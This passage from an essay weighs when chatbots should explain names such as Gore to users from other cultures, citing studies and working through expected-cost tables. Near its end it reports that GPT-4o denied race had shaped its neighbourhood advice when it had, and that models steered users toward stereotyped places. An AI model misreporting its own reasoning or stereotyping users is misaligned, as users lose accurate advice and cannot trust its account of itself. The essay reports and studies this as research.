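A chatbot could leave names unexplained and let users tap one to see an explanation. Readers who know Gore would lose nothing, and the explanation could be as long as the footnotes that Han and colleagues' translators preferred. Suppose a tap counts as a loss of 0.5 and 60 per cent of users know Gore. If everyone else taps his name, the average loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, compared with 0.60 for a gloss in the text. If only half of them tap, and the rest bear the full loss of 4 for a missing explanation, the average rises to 0.90. Tapping is therefore better than a gloss only if most users who need the explanation open it, and chatbot users may not.

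Some users won't realise that they need help, but their questions can show what they don't know. A person who asks what Gore did as president reveals a mistaken belief that he held the office, and a good reply would correct it without waiting for a request. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested three models on 882 questions that took a false claim about a German political party for granted, and the models had considerable difficulty rejecting the claims. In one case, Llama explained why voters might be angry that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls, although the party does favour them.

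Users can also state their preferences in advance through the standing instructions that ChatGPT and Claude both allow. *Epistemic Alignment* analyses 128 of these that users had shared on Reddit. One reads "im not american, do not put units in american", followed by a list of forbidden units. Another user invented a scale for answer length, where 1 meant brief and 3 meant in-depth. People who post their instructions on Reddit are probably better at writing them than most users, yet they still had to make up their own vocabulary.

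When the researchers examined the two companies' products in 2025, both accepted instructions as plain text but didn't show users whether or how an answer had followed them. The researchers propose structured settings and notes that show how a preference affected the answer. For glosses, a setting could simply be "explain American references". This would be more useful to the model than the user's country, because it concerns what the user knows and lets a film enthusiast in Chennai exclude Hollywood. But users can't list every name they have never heard of, so the model would still have to estimate whether they know each one.

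### The dispute over adapting to culture

Most people never write such instructions, so a model usually has to decide whether to use a user's apparent culture. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that it should. They consider culture a reasonable starting estimate for a user the model knows nothing else about, and say the model should revise that estimate as it learns more. They argue that a system that can't adapt serves people from less represented cultures badly and pushes them to adapt to it instead.

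On one view, knowing many facts about many cultures isn't enough, because there will always be groups the model knows little about. In a thought experiment illustrating this, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages between two pairs of castaways. When a third pair arrives, with different habits and memories, imitation fails. The octopus would have to notice the difference, keep the conversation going and learn quickly from it.

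Saha, Pandey and Choudhury use the term *meta-cultural competence* for an ability that includes knowing that practices vary, explaining what the other person may not know, and asking when something is unclear. A model with this competence should be unsure which side of the road people drive on when no country is named, and become more certain when one is. They tried 25 such questions on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Naming the country made it more certain on 48 per cent of the questions for India and the United States, but only 24 per cent for Iran. This was a small demonstration, but it suggests that a model can't be relied on to adapt well just because someone tells it to.

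*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for caution. The researchers sent seven models 120,000 invented requests for advice on choosing a US university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, and others hinted at it through dialect or an interest or organisation associated with a racial group. The models shifted their recommendations towards places with more people of that race, even when the user had only mentioned an associated interest, though dialect had little effect.

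Adapting could also narrow what users saw. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents. Users also couldn't reliably find out whether race had influenced the advice. When GPT-4o denied that it had influenced its advice to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had suggested were 15.9 per cent Black on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the request contained no hint of race. A user in Chennai who asked why a summary didn't explain Gore might get an equally unreliable answer.

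The same experiment also supports adapting to the user. When requests gave no hint of race, the recommendations closely resembled those for White users. Removing every sign of identity got rid of the stereotypes but left a default that suited one group best. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore want models to use identity when the user wants them to, and to be open about doing so.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a model should do when the user has given no sign of what they know, and the answer may depend on the task. A recommendation based on a stereotype can keep a student from hearing about a suitable university, whereas a gloss based on one does less harm because the reader can skip the few extra words. Omitting a gloss because of a stereotype is riskier than adding one, since the reader may not realise that other people got an explanation. This suggests that a model should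 be more willing to add a gloss because of a user's culture than to omit one, though an added gloss can still insult people if it fits a demeaning stereotype.

### Two migrants with the same name and address

Consider two people called Lakshmi who live in Ohio. One grew up in Chennai and moved twenty years ago as an adult, and the other moved at the age of four. Suppose the first has a 0.91 chance of knowing an Indian entity and a 0.96 chance of knowing an American one, as in the earlier example of a migrant with full exposure to both cultures. The second knows what other Americans know. With the same costs as before, the average expected cost per name is:

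| Names the model explains | Moved as an adult | Moved at age four |
|---|---|---|
| All names | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Only Indian names | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Only American names | 0.66 | 2.25 |
| No names | 0.26 | 2.00 |

For the woman who moved as an adult, the best policy is to recognise that she knows both cultures and explain nothing. Treating her as simply Indian or simply American is worse, and ignoring culture and explaining everything is the worst. Her case supports the argument in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) that models should adapt to individual users, because culture affects people differently and isn't tied to one country.

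Kantharuban and colleagues worry about cases like that of the woman who moved at four. A model that treated her as Indian because of her name would serve her nine times worse than one that treated her as American.

The model can't distinguish the two women by name or address. If they are equally likely to be the user, explaining only the Indian names has the lowest average loss, at 0.39, compared with 0.72 for explaining everything and 1.46 for explaining only the American names. The model should therefore give the address more weight than the name, though this is still a guess based on presumed culture. Reasoning explicitly about the user's background, which helped models choose the right units of measurement, might also help them weigh these cues. But if the user mentions having heard Subbulakshmi sing in Madras (now Chennai), the model should give that remark more weight than either cue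 and stop explaining famous Carnatic singers to her.
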